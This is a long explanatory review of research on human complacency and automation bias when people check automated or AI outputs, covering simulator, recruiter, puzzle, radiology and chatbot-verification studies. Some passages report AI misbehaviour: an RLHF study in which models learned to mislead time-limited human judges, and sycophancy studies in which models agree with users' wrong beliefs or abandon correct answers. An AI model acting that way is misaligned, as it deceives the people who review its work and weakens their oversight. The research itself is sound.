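In the 88-person experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Of the five students who had checked everything and still followed the aid, four could not report the readings correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower, and one could not recall how two readings related to each other. The fifth knew what the readings showed but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Of the 77 students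 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". They think the students kept checking as they had learned to but stopped paying attention to the results. They consider confirmation bias an unlikely explanation because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

That argument isn't conclusive. An operator would expect a normal nitrogen flow if the aid's diagnosis were right, so the three students misremembered the reading in the aid's favour. They may have glanced at the number and seen what they expected, or they may have taken in nothing and worked out a plausible answer from the diagnosis when the researchers asked. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations, and a sample of four people is too small to settle the question.

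More checking would not have helped these students under either explanation, because they had already opened everything they needed. They chose good tests but drew the wrong conclusion from the results. Ruth would make the same mistake if she tried Daniel's leap-year dates, glanced at the result and moved on because she expected a pass. A program that compared the result with the expected answer would prevent that mistake, but it might not help someone like the one student who knew what the readings showed.

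### Whether attention explains both problems

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately, mostly because complacency came up in work on monitoring machines and automation bias in work on decision aids. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that the two overlap and that attention has a central role in both. On this account, an operator with other tasks shifts her attention away from the automated one. She may then overlook a fault that the aid didn't report, or accept a diagnosis she would have rejected if she had attended to the readings.

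In the 88-person experiment, six of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis left necessary readings unopened, and another four opened them but could not report what they showed. Only one person seems to have weighed the evidence and decided in favour of the aid. Manzey's group also cites a study in which pilots in a simulator looked at the indicator showing their flight system's mode and still made errors about the mode. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, which are stronger evidence of looking than mouse clicks.

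Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention. The life-support experiments can't show whether people would check better without extra jobs, because everyone had the same ones. The most automated aid reduced students' sense of workload the most, which should have left them more attention for the readings, but they did not catch significantly more errors.

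If people generally withdrew attention from automation, those who overlooked missed alarms should also have been more likely to follow wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues found no such link and concluded that the two errors are independent. The attention account could still be right if operators decide separately how much attention to give the alarm and the diagnoses. But that version would be harder to refute, because it is consistent with both a link and no link.

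Reichenbach and colleagues expected complacency to build through a feedback loop. Each correct diagnosis would increase people's trust, so they would check less, and when nothing went wrong they would check even less the next time. Trust did rise among students who had not seen the aid fail, but their checking of the necessary readings did not decline significantly. People who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were also no more likely to follow a wrong one than people who had seen five. Two hours may be too short for the loop to develop.

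Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In the 88-person experiment, the early failure prevented most but not all commission errors. The experiment supports their conclusion more clearly for instructions, because every student who followed a wrong diagnosis had heard the warning to check.

The account also groups behaviour that may have different causes. An operator who opens a reading without taking it in has had a lapse of attention, but one who skips an awkward intervention after 18 correct diagnoses may have decided that it isn't worth the effort. Paying more attention to the readings would not change that decision, which could even be right if an error would do little harm. An experimenter could separate the two causes by making the consequences of an error more serious and seeing whether people who skip steps begin to take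 them.

### What the logs leave out

The participants were engineering students with several hours of training, and most saw only one or two wrong diagnoses. Operators at work may use the same system for years, so they know it better than the students did, but they have also had much longer to form habits. Parasuraman and Manzey report that both novices and experts show complacency and automation bias, so there is little reason to assume that experience alone would prevent either problem.

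Checking in the simulator is also unusually well defined, because for each diagnosis the students had learned a short list of steps that show whether it is right. A programmer who reviews a thousand lines of AI-written code has no such list. A company could record which files she opened but could not calculate a checking score from that, and even a perfect score would not show that she had understood what she read.

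The logs also don't record why people opened a reading. An operator who opened the nitrogen flow hoping to catch the aid in a mistake would get the same score as one who opened it to reassure herself that the diagnosis was right. An experimenter could ask operators to predict each reading before it appeared, which would show whether they expected it to agree with the aid. But writing down a prediction might also make people more likely to notice when the reading is different, so asking for one could remove the problem the experimenter wanted to study.

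## Experiments on how a system's reliability changes the reviewer's effort

The aids in the life-support simulator were wrong only once or twice per session, so those experiments can't show whether people would have checked more if the aid had failed more often. Other researchers have varied how often a system fails and measured the errors people miss.

A more accurate AI leaves a reviewer fewer errors to find. If she also finds a smaller share of them, her review contributes much less. The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

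| In 1,000 outputs | Less accurate AI | More accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Share of errors the reviewer misses | 40% | 80% |
| Errors she removes | 60 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 16 |

The finished work improves, with 16 errors remaining instead of 40. Almost all of the improvement comes from the better AI, whose output would contain only 20 errors without any review. The reviewer now reads 250 outputs for each error she removes, compared with about 17 before. The finished work would contain more errors with the better AI only if she had missed fewer than 16 of the first AI's 100 errors.

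These totals count all errors equally. If each of the better AI's errors did ten times as much harm, the 16 that got through would do four times as much damage as the other AI's 40. The remaining errors may also be systematic, like the leap-year fault, and affect the same customers repeatedly. Someone who plants errors can also put them where the reviewer has stopped looking, so a miss rate measured on accidental errors would be too low for planted ones.

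### Monitoring automation that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to work on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants were supposed to catch those. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

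After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. This doesn't show that people watch good automation less closely than bad automation, because some people in the constant group had automation that was poor throughout. Perhaps people in the constant group settled into a routine because nothing prompted them to reconsider how closely to watch.

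When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This fits the idea that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. A programmer who has to review an AI's code while writing her own may therefore miss more errors than a colleague who only reviews.

In two studies reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. They also did worse on more demanding monitoring tasks. The dissertation on this research, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004),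 describes a second experiment that tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. People's monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience.

People who reported more trust also monitored worse, but trust may not have been the cause. A more reliable system gives people more reason to trust it, but it also fails less often, and rare failures could be harder to notice even for someone who did not trust the system.

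### The first failure after a run of correct advice

In an experiment from *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people ran a simulated process-control system. Some had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then unexpectedly either gave a wrong diagnosis or disappeared. A control group never had an aid.

While it worked, the aid made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Missing advice and wrong advice both partly reversed these benefits, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People who lost the aid mainly took longer. They knew they had to find the diagnosis themselves, whereas a wrong diagnosis looked just like the correct ones before it. An AI that stops responding may therefore cause fewer mistakes than one that gives a wrong answer in its usual style.

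In a NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) argued that people handle the first failure especially badly because it is totally unexpected. Studies disagree about whether people handle the first failure worse than later ones. In the life-support simulator, students who had only been warned noticed the second fault the system missed far more often than the first, but a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow a wrong one. Having seen the system fail may therefore matter more than how long it has been right.

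How much a first failure harms performance can also depend on how much the automation does. Wickens describes an experiment in which people moved a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. Some steered along a guidance line themselves, and others had an autopilot that followed it. They practiced for several hours and then completed six trials with correct coordinates. On the seventh trial, the coordinates were wrong and the warning for nearby hazards also failed. People with the autopilot did better than the others when the coordinates were right but worse when they were wrong. A combined analysis of other studies found the same pattern, although Manzey and colleagues' small comparison of three aids did not.

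### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists who study visual search vary how often a target appears, usually without any automation. In a typical task, someone looks at a series of images and decides whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. *Prevalence* is the proportion of images that contain the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which lowering prevalence from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when prevalence is low.

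These people have no AI to trust, so trust can't explain why they miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading theory in which people have two thresholds, one for how much evidence they need before reporting a target and one for how long they search before giving up. Research has consistently found that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people require. They can still tell targets from other items about as well as before, but they report fewer targets, so they usually raise fewer false alarms too.

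It can be reasonable to require more evidence of a fault when a system is more reliable. Suppose a suspicious line appears in 50% of faulty programs and 10% of correct ones. If half of all programs are faulty, a program with such a line has an 83% chance of being faulty. If only 1% are faulty, the chance is about 5%. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should report the program in the first case and approve it in the second. But if missing a fault is much worse than raising a false alarm, she should investigate in both cases.

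Feedback also seems to affect how people respond to rare targets. When people learn after each trial whether they were right, they mostly hear that there was no target, and so they learn that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and on identifying blast cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to report targets, but only if they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets when real ones became rare. Someone who reviews AI outputs and seldom learns which approvals were mistakes may therefore be less affected by the rarity of errors than laboratory participants who get feedback, unless she already expects errors to be rare.

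Lapses of attention may contribute more to the problem than this theory suggests. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The target appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, people reported whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of this difference.

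The experiment gave no feedback, so the rarity effect can occur without it. But the researchers relied on people to report when their minds wandered, and could not control it. The analysis therefore doesn't prove that keeping people attentive would remove most of the effect.

### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether a more accurate AI makes professionals put in less effort. He hired 181 recruiters to judge whether job applicants had enough mathematical ability for an interview. The applicants' CVs came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers.

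Each recruiter judged 44 CVs. The first four came without AI advice. For the next eight, recruiters in three of the groups saw an AI's recommendation. After each of these 12 decisions, everyone learned whether it was right. The last 32 decisions counted towards a bonus of up to $20, and recruiters got no feedback on them.

One group had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, another had one that was right about 85% of the time, and a third had recommendations that were always right. A fourth group had no AI. Recruiters with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. After excluding 19 people who failed an attention check, Dell’Acqua estimated the following results:

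| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds spent on each CV | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better AI spent much less time than those with the 75% AI, but not significantly less than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI were "falling asleep at the wheel", but it would be more accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work harder. Recruiters with the weaker AI took longer without opening significantly more sections of each CV. Similarly, students who caught the wrong diagnosis in Manzey and colleagues' simulator spent longer on each reading.

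The claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions is less well supported. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which was not significant (p ≈ 0.5). Scores on a second measure, which gave more credit for confidence in correct decisions, were about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale with the weaker AI, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.06.

Recruiters with the 85% AI were right slightly more often than those with no AI, though the difference was not significant. Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done much better if they had followed all of its advice. He also quotes a summary in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which wrongly says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

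The averages also make it possible to estimate which advice the recruiters rejected. A decision is correct if it matches correct advice or rejects wrong advice. If A is the share of correct decisions, F the share that match the AI's advice, and E the share of advice that is wrong, then:

share of cases in which the recruiter rejects wrong advice = (A + E − F) / 2

| In 1,000 CVs | 75% AI | 85% AI |
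|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 236 | 78 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 | 72 |
| Correct advice rejected | 232 | 184 |
| Wrong final decisions | 246 | 256 |

These are rough estimates, because they combine approximate accuracy figures with averages from a statistical model. Still, the two groups made a similar number of mistakes in different ways. Recruiters with the weaker AI caught about 94% of its errors but rejected nearly a third of its correct advice, so their review added about as many errors as it removed. Those with the better AI caught about half of its errors and rejected over a fifth of its correct advice, so their review added more errors than it removed.

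People who were right only 72% of the time on their own caught 94% of the weaker AI's errors. This is surprising, and it probably means that the weaker AI tended to be wrong about applicants who were easy to judge. The two AIs used different algorithms, so they may have differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as the number.

The instructions also differed in wording, not just in the accuracy figures. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers and doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

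### Effort, practice and visible errors

Reviewers of a better system may miss a larger share of its errors because they put in less effort, they have less practice recognising errors, or the errors are harder to see. These causes need different remedies, since a bonus for careful work won't help a reviewer who can't recognise the error.

Two experiments give fairly direct evidence that effort changes. Recruiters spent longer on each CV when they had the weaker AI, and people in the search experiment reported more lapses of attention when targets were rare. Competition from other tasks also seems to matter, as it did in the flight simulation.

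Lack of practice is harder to study because most experiments are too short for people to lose a skill. Wickens gives the example of people who forget how to do long division because they always use a calculator. He also argues that people remember less about a system when they are not controlling it, and so find a failure harder to understand. Bailey's participants got worse at monitoring over several sessions, which could reflect lost practice or falling effort. Recruiters also had different amounts of practice at spotting errors, because in the eight training decisions with AI advice, someone with the 75% AI could expect to see two errors and someone with the 85% AI only about one.

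The miss rate can rise even if the reviewer's effort and skill stay the same, because the errors are harder to see. Suppose the less accurate AI in the example makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and the reviewer catches all the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones, so she misses 40%. If the better AI makes four obvious errors and 16 subtle ones, the same reviewer misses 80%. A researcher who saw only the miss rates might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become complacent.

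An air traffic control experiment that Wickens describes shows that it matters how easily people can see an aid's errors. The 48 participants, who all had air traffic control experience, used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Its advice was perfect until it recommended a manoeuvre that would create a conflict with another aircraft. A standard radar display shows aircraft from above, which makes conflicts between climbing or descending aircraft hard to see. Half of the participants also had a side view that showed altitude. The failure affected their performance much less than that of the other participants, although the aid had been equally reliable for both groups.

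An AI's training can also make its errors harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people are likely to approve of. People had limited time to judge the models' answers to reading questions and solutions to programming problems. The training did not make the models better at these tasks, but people accepted wrong outputs more often. The models were much weaker than current ones, so the results can't show how often people miss errors today.

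An experimenter could separate the three causes by putting identical errors into the outputs of a more accurate and a less accurate AI. If people still missed more errors with the more accurate AI, the reason could not be that its errors were harder to see. The experimenter could then ask the same people to find errors in outputs they knew were faulty, to test whether they could recognise them.

### When checking less is the right response

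Checking a better system less can be a good decision, as the formal analysis showed, and Dell'Acqua's own mathematical model leads to the same conclusion. A person in the model can either follow the AI or put in effort that guarantees the right answer. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and putting in the effort subtracts C. She should therefore put in the effort only when the AI's chance of being wrong is greater than C.

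Suppose the effort of checking reduces her payoff by 0.1. If the AI's advice is worthless and both answers are equally likely, she always checks and is always right. If a better AI is wrong only 5% of the time, she follows it and is wrong just as often. Her decisions are less accurate than before, but she expects to gain 0.95 by following the AI and only 0.90 by checking. Following it is therefore not over-reliance, at least if she bears the consequences of her own mistakes. If the AI improves further, her decisions become more accurate again. Dell'Acqua therefore finds that accuracy can be highest with a useless AI or a perfect one, and lower in between.

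The model also implies that underestimating the AI never makes people's decisions less accurate, because it assumes that extra checking always gives them the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges making this assumption to keep the mathematics simple. Real recruiters were right only 72% of the time without an AI, and those whose AI was always right wrongly rejected about 15% of its recommendations. When a reviewer is less reliable than the AI, more effort helps only if it lets her tell good advice from bad.

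In the illustrative example, if each review takes five minutes, removing one error takes about 21 hours with the better AI and 83 minutes with the less accurate one. Spending 21 hours is a poor use of time if the outputs are birthday countdowns, but it may be worthwhile if each error could cause a dangerous bleed.

A reviewer may also be able to check fewer outputs more carefully. Suppose she knows that 100 of the 1,000 outputs contain ten of the better AI's 20 errors. If she reviewed only those 100 and caught 60% of their errors, she would remove six errors, compared with four from a quick look at everything. The other 900 outputs would go unreviewed, so this would be a bad policy if someone might have planted errors among them.

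## Experiments with AI answers that are sometimes wrong

Dell'Acqua's recruiters received the AI's advice without asking for it. Chatbot users usually decide for themselves whether to ask, and Shaw and Nave (2026) gave their participants that choice in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. All participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

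In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
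| Solved the puzzle correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They recorded only whether people opened the chat and what they finally answered, so they had to infer the lack of scrutiny. Someone who worked through the puzzle, got 10 cents and then saw that the AI agreed would also count as having surrendered.

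There were probably many such people, because the AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. For a rough calculation, assume that people got 45.8% of the puzzles right when they did not consult the AI. The averages in the table then imply that those who did consult it were right about 92% of the time when it was right and 19% of the time when it was wrong. So for every 100 times people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they answered wrongly about 81 times. If they would have scored 45.8% without the AI, they would have made about 54 of those errors anyway, and the AI caused the other 27. The people who consulted it may have been weaker at the puzzles, since those who enjoy effortful thinking consulted it less. Both error counts would then be higher, but the difference would still be 27, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random.

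Someone who copied every AI answer would have been right about half the time, slightly more often than people working without an AI. But participants could have done better by checking the answers. Adding the prices of the bat and the ball takes a few seconds and shows that 10 cents is wrong.

People with access to the AI rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, 11.7 points higher than people without it (65.3). Their average accuracy was only about 5.5 points higher. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the AI gave them more wrong answers.

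In a second study of 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without AI, 32.6% of them were right, compared with 46.9% of people with no time limit. Hurried people who used the AI at least twice answered correctly 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 12.1% of the time when it was wrong. Copying a reliable AI's answers can therefore be a sensible response to a deadline.

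### Paying people to be right

The third study tested whether 450 people would follow fewer wrong AI answers if they had a reason to be careful. About half earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Everyone did one puzzle without AI.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers after consulting the AI | 87.6% | 92.2% |
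| Rejected wrong answers after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers and accepted slightly more right ones. They had therefore become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since general suspicion would have made them reject more of both. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces cognitive surrender but does not eliminate it.

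The row for puzzles without AI suggests a more modest conclusion, that the bonus and feedback may simply have made people think harder about every puzzle. They raised accuracy by about 22 points on puzzles without AI, but by only 15 points when the AI was wrong. Compared with having no AI, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the group without the bonus and 19 points in the group with it. The difference between those two losses could easily be due to chance, because each person had only one puzzle without AI. Still, these figures give no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm a wrong answer did compared with having no AI.

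The study also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback let people discover that the AI was often wrong, which they might have learned more simply from a warning. Reviewers at work rarely find out within seconds whether they were right to approve something.

In this study, people rated their confidence after each puzzle. They were more confident on puzzles where they could use the AI, and about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. A reviewer who rechecks only the answers she feels unsure about would therefore miss many of the AI's errors. Her confidence would still be of some use, because a rating ten points higher went with 22% better odds of being right.

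Across the studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so except in the group with feedback, someone who had just relied on the AI seven times might have reported trusting it for that reason.

### Doctors and nurses

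These puzzles are designed to mislead, and most people have no training in them, whereas radiologists are experts at reading the images they review. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

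| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on those cases could not have identified who would catch an error.

The figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so the fall in accuracy combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. In the first puzzle study, accuracy was about 40 points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but only 14 points lower than with no AI.

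In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the same nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the patient healthy in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven when they saw the false alarm. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. This is better evidence that wrong advice itself changes people's judgments. But nine readers are too few to show that experience gives complete protection, and even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

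A larger study shows how the rate at which people agree with wrong advice can mislead. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) reported on 210 nurses and physicians who judged whether the skin around chronic wounds had been damaged by moisture. The participants knew that they would see an AI's recommendation but not that it could be wrong. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and participants agreed with about 39% of those. But the question was essentially yes or no, so someone who ignored the AI and guessed at random would have agreed with about 50%.

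People with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for people without it. People who had judged wounds more accurately before seeing any advice also agreed with fewer of them, as did those who thought the system was less useful. Kücking and colleagues point out that non-specialists, who have the most to gain from such a system, are also the most likely to follow its mistakes.

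Researchers have used the same kind of score for advice from language models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors interpreted breast images. A response counted as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, which would include mistakes the trainees had made independently of the AI.

One way around this is to compare groups. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tests whether wrong recommendations from a language model make physicians' diagnoses worse when they are free to ignore the model. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial began in June 2025, enrolled 50 people and randomly assigned them to two groups, and the graders did not know who was in which. It compares recommendations that contain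 errors with recommendations that don't. A trial with only those two groups can show how much worse diagnoses are when the advice contains errors, but it would need a third group, without AI, to show whether physicians would have done better with no advice.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians made a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer, and then tried again. After responses that the researchers classed as biased, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse. The estimated odds ratio was 46, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 5,868, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size. The outcome is also ambiguous because it includes physicians who kept a wrong first diagnosis after seeing a bad answer. The AI failed to help them but did not mislead them.

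The physicians also tended to give the biased responses neutral or negative ratings, so some of them seem to have noticed that an answer was poor but been unable to replace it with a better one. Another source of information would help a reviewer in that position more than another warning would.

### What people look at before they accept an answer

None of these experiments shows whether people looked for such a source. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people deal with false but plausible answers from AI systems, such as a company's customer-service chatbot. They distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision).

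All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Researchers often tried to make people more sceptical, then inferred that they had succeeded because people relied on the AI less.

Researchers need to observe how people do a task, because people's own reports of how it went can be misleading. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people chose cars using either a search engine or a language model. People who used the language model were more satisfied with the experience, even when their decisions were less accurate.

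In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They asked 199 people to install a browser extension that logged the web pages they visited, then gave them six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could message the chatbot, click a button that searched the web for the question, or use any other source.

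The chatbot gave some participants neutral answers and gave others the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!"

Most people opened ordinary web pages either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). People were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The best predictor of checking was how much people trusted chatbots in general. Those who trusted them more opened fewer pages, although here too they answered the questions about trust at the end.

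The experiment probably understates how often people accept answers unchecked. Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, judging that they had made no real effort. That may be true, but these participants also behaved most like complacent reviewers. Many other people left the study when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them.

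Opening more web pages did not make people more accurate. This is limited evidence against fact-checking in general, because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. For the plant question, the wrong answer was Venezuela, and Wikipedia's page on countries with high biodiversity ranked it above Colombia, the right answer, so a person who looked up Venezuela could find support for the error. Many participants said they accepted an answer when several sources agreed on it, but this is a good rule only if the sources did not make the same mistake.

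Aslett and colleagues (2024), cited by Yazan and colleagues, found a similar problem with news. In five experiments, people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. People with low digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results. Similarly, in the plant experiment, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although their familiarity did not predict whether they checked. They may have been better at judging what they found.

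The warm style had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth makes people favour the chatbot when their sources conflict. The evidence that warmth has a larger effect when the chatbot is wrong is weak, because it increased agreement with right answers by almost as much (p = 0.057). Accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong did not fall significantly. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

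### Asking the same chatbot again

People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to message the chatbot in the experiment. Yazan and colleagues conclude that these people were using the chatbot to check its own answers. They infer this from the number of messages and pages, so some messages may instead have been requests for more detail. But asking a chatbot whether it is sure feels like checking, so it matters how much reassurance the reply can provide.

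Suppose a chatbot stands by all of its right answers and nine out of ten of its wrong ones. Its confirmation is then no better than the weak test of glancing over the code, and lowers a 10% chance of error only to 9.1%.

An AI's reply also depends on how the person asks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite two 2025 studies. Wang and colleagues found that when a user stated a wrong belief, such as "I believe the answer is X", models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Fanous and colleagues tested models on medical and mathematical questions and found that in 14.7% of cases, a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed.

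If Ruth asks the AI, "This handles leap years, doesn't it?", it might say yes even if the function is faulty. If she says she doubts it, the AI might apologise and rewrite a correct function, so she learns little from either reply. She would learn more by running the function on Daniel's leap-year dates, because the correct results don't depend on how she phrases a question.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did. The researchers had prepared the chatbot's first answers, but it could search the web before replying to a message, so a follow-up could bring in new information. Among questions where the first answer was wrong, the benefit was not statistically significant.

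Yazan and colleagues also recommend checking with a different AI, because people who did this more often were more accurate overall. But they were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AIs more than usual. People who consult several AIs may therefore be more accurate for some reason other than the consulting.

### Questions that lead to their own answers

People can bias their own checks without a chatbot's help. Batista and Griffiths describe work by Leung and Urminsky (2025) on what people type into search engines. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful tends to search for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The search engine then returns pages about risks, which strengthens the belief. People don't recognise that their searches are narrow, and they don't correct for it.

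This kind of search has little diagnostic value, because pages about the risks of caffeine would exist even if caffeine did most people more good than harm. The doctor would have the same problem if she checked the AI's drug list by searching for "warfarin aspirin interaction". A search for "drugs that interact with warfarin" would be more likely to lead her to fluconazole.

A chatbot can produce new examples to fit whatever the user has said, while a search engine selects from pages that other people wrote for their own reasons. Batista and Griffiths show that such tailored examples can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and has no wish to be proved right.

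Suppose someone doing the 2-4-6 task thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up in twos" or "any even numbers". She tells a chatbot that she believes the first, narrower rule, and it offers 8-10-12 as a further example. If she would expect to see that triple 10% of the time under the narrow rule and 1% of the time under the broad one, then by Bayes' rule her confidence in the narrow rule should rise from 50% to 91%. A second example of the same kind would raise it to 99%.

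Her arithmetic is correct, but she assumed that the true rule produced the examples. The chatbot built them from her guess and would have offered the same ones if the broad rule were true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her confidence should have stayed at 50%.

If a large group of people start with the same beliefs, and half tell the chatbot the narrow rule and half the broad one, the first half will see triples like 8-10-12. The second half will mostly see irregular triples such as 40-6-18, which rule out the narrow rule. Almost everyone will end up certain, but the group will still be split in half, whichever rule is true. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if people choose their guesses in proportion to how strongly they believe them, an example built from the guess leaves the group's average beliefs unchanged.

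### A 2-4-6 task in which the AI chooses the examples

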